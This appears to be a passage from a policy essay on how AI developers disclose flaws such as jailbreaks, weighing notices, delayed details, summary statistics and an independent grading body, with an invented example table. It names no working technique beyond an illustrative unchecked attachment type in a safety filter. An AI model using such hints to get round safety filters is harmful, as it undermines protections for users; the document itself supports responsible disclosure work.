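Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased. Someone later finds that it discriminates against a group the auditor did not examine. If the flaw is disclosed, people in that group can be more careful about the model, the developer can correct it, and the auditor can include the group when testing other companies' models. If the developer repairs the model quietly, the auditor doesn't learn of the flaw and will probably miss it elsewhere.

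They also suggest a catalogue of AI flaws modelled on the CVE catalogue. Building it will take time. The CVE catalogue began in 1999, but the shared list of weaknesses and the naming scheme for affected products came only in the mid-2000s.

A weakness of the proposal is that the developer writes the first description of what its model is for, and could describe a narrow purpose and treat everything else as out of scope. Adding common uses later would partly correct this, but only after enough people had relied on the model for those uses.

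FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues describe, is a more practical first step. Researchers from six American universities released it in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process, so people who find flaws don't have to work out where to report them at each company. If Arora and his coauthors are right that vendors respond faster when the centre is involved, the tool could also speed up repairs. But AI companies can still decline to take part, and the tool is at an early stage.

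### Publishing part of the information

A developer can recover some of what is lost through secrecy without publishing every detail of a flaw. Suppose a researcher privately reports a serious jailbreak of a hosted chatbot. Nobody has exploited the jailbreak, and the chatbot's ordinary users can do nothing about it. The table gives an invented example of each kind of partial disclosure.

| Approach | What the public might read | What an attacker learns |
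|---|---|---|
| Notice without detail | "On 3 May a researcher reported a serious jailbreak. We aim to fix it by 1 August." | A working jailbreak exists |
| Delayed detail | "Until 20 June, our safety filter did not check one type of attachment." | Where to look in similar products |
| Summary statistics | "From April to June we confirmed 31 jailbreaks, four of them severe. The median repair took 12 days." | Roughly how often jailbreaks succeed and how long they last |
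| Independent decision | "A review panel agreed that we could withhold one flaw until 1 September." | A flaw exists that was serious enough to review |

**Notice without detail** puts pressure on the developer, because everyone can see when the deadline passes. It also gives a customer like the bank something to ask about. For a general chatbot it reveals very little, since attackers already assume that jailbreaks exist. It reveals more about a small product with a single function, because an attacker can work out where to search from the name alone. Other developers gain almost nothing from it, because they can't tell whether their own products have the same problem.

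For installed software, a patch can reveal details of a flaw that the notice leaves out. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) report that attacks increased sharply after vendors patched previously unknown flaws, then gradually declined.

Publishing the details after a delay is much more useful to other developers. It also lets researchers take credit for their work, which makes them more willing to keep quiet in the meantime. Choosing the length of the delay is difficult. The 14 days that Stanley's mailing list allows may be enough to correct a few lines of code, but not to retrain a model, and a longer delay gives other people more time to find the flaw. A sensible agreement would set a date and let either side bring it forward if a second report arrives or attacks begin.

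**Summary statistics** help buyers and officials most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long repairs take. Repair times are probably the most useful, because inviting more reports doesn't make a company look worse on that measure. The number of jailbreaks means little unless readers also know how many people were looking for them and for how long. If one company confirms 40 jailbreaks after 10,000 hours of testing and another confirms 10 after 100 hours, the second company's model is easier to break.

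These figures reveal almost nothing about any particular flaw unless there are very few flaws to count. If a company reports one severe jailbreak and no repair for the quarter, attackers know that a severe jailbreak is still unfixed. Publishing the figures a few months late would solve most of this problem. However, the figures also depend on accurate grading, and a company that grades its own reports can hide severe jailbreaks by classifying them as moderate.

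**An independent organisation** proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave would address that problem. It would accept reports all year, check who is submitting them and grade every report on the same scale. It would notify all the affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable repair. Afterwards it would help the researcher to publish, pay a bounty from money the companies provide, and release the statistics. They suggest that, until such an organisation exists, a researcher should be able to appeal to an outside expert. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve that decision, and the published totals would include it.

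The organisation's collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves and intelligence agencies. It would depend on money from the companies whose reports it graded, and it would need enough staff to separate reports of real flaws from worthless ones. Bachmeyer mentioned in his exchange with ROI AI that the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had to cancel their bounty because they received so many poor AI-generated reports.

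It would also cover only the flaws that outsiders reported. A company's own staff may find many more, and those are the easiest for the company to keep quiet. For the reviewers to examine these too, developers would have to give them a confidential list of every serious flaw they had withheld, with the reasons. The reviewers could then check a sample and ask customers in confidence whether they would have acted differently had they known. Microsoft's decision not to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log would have been a good case to review, because a hospital or a bank could have explained what it used the log for.
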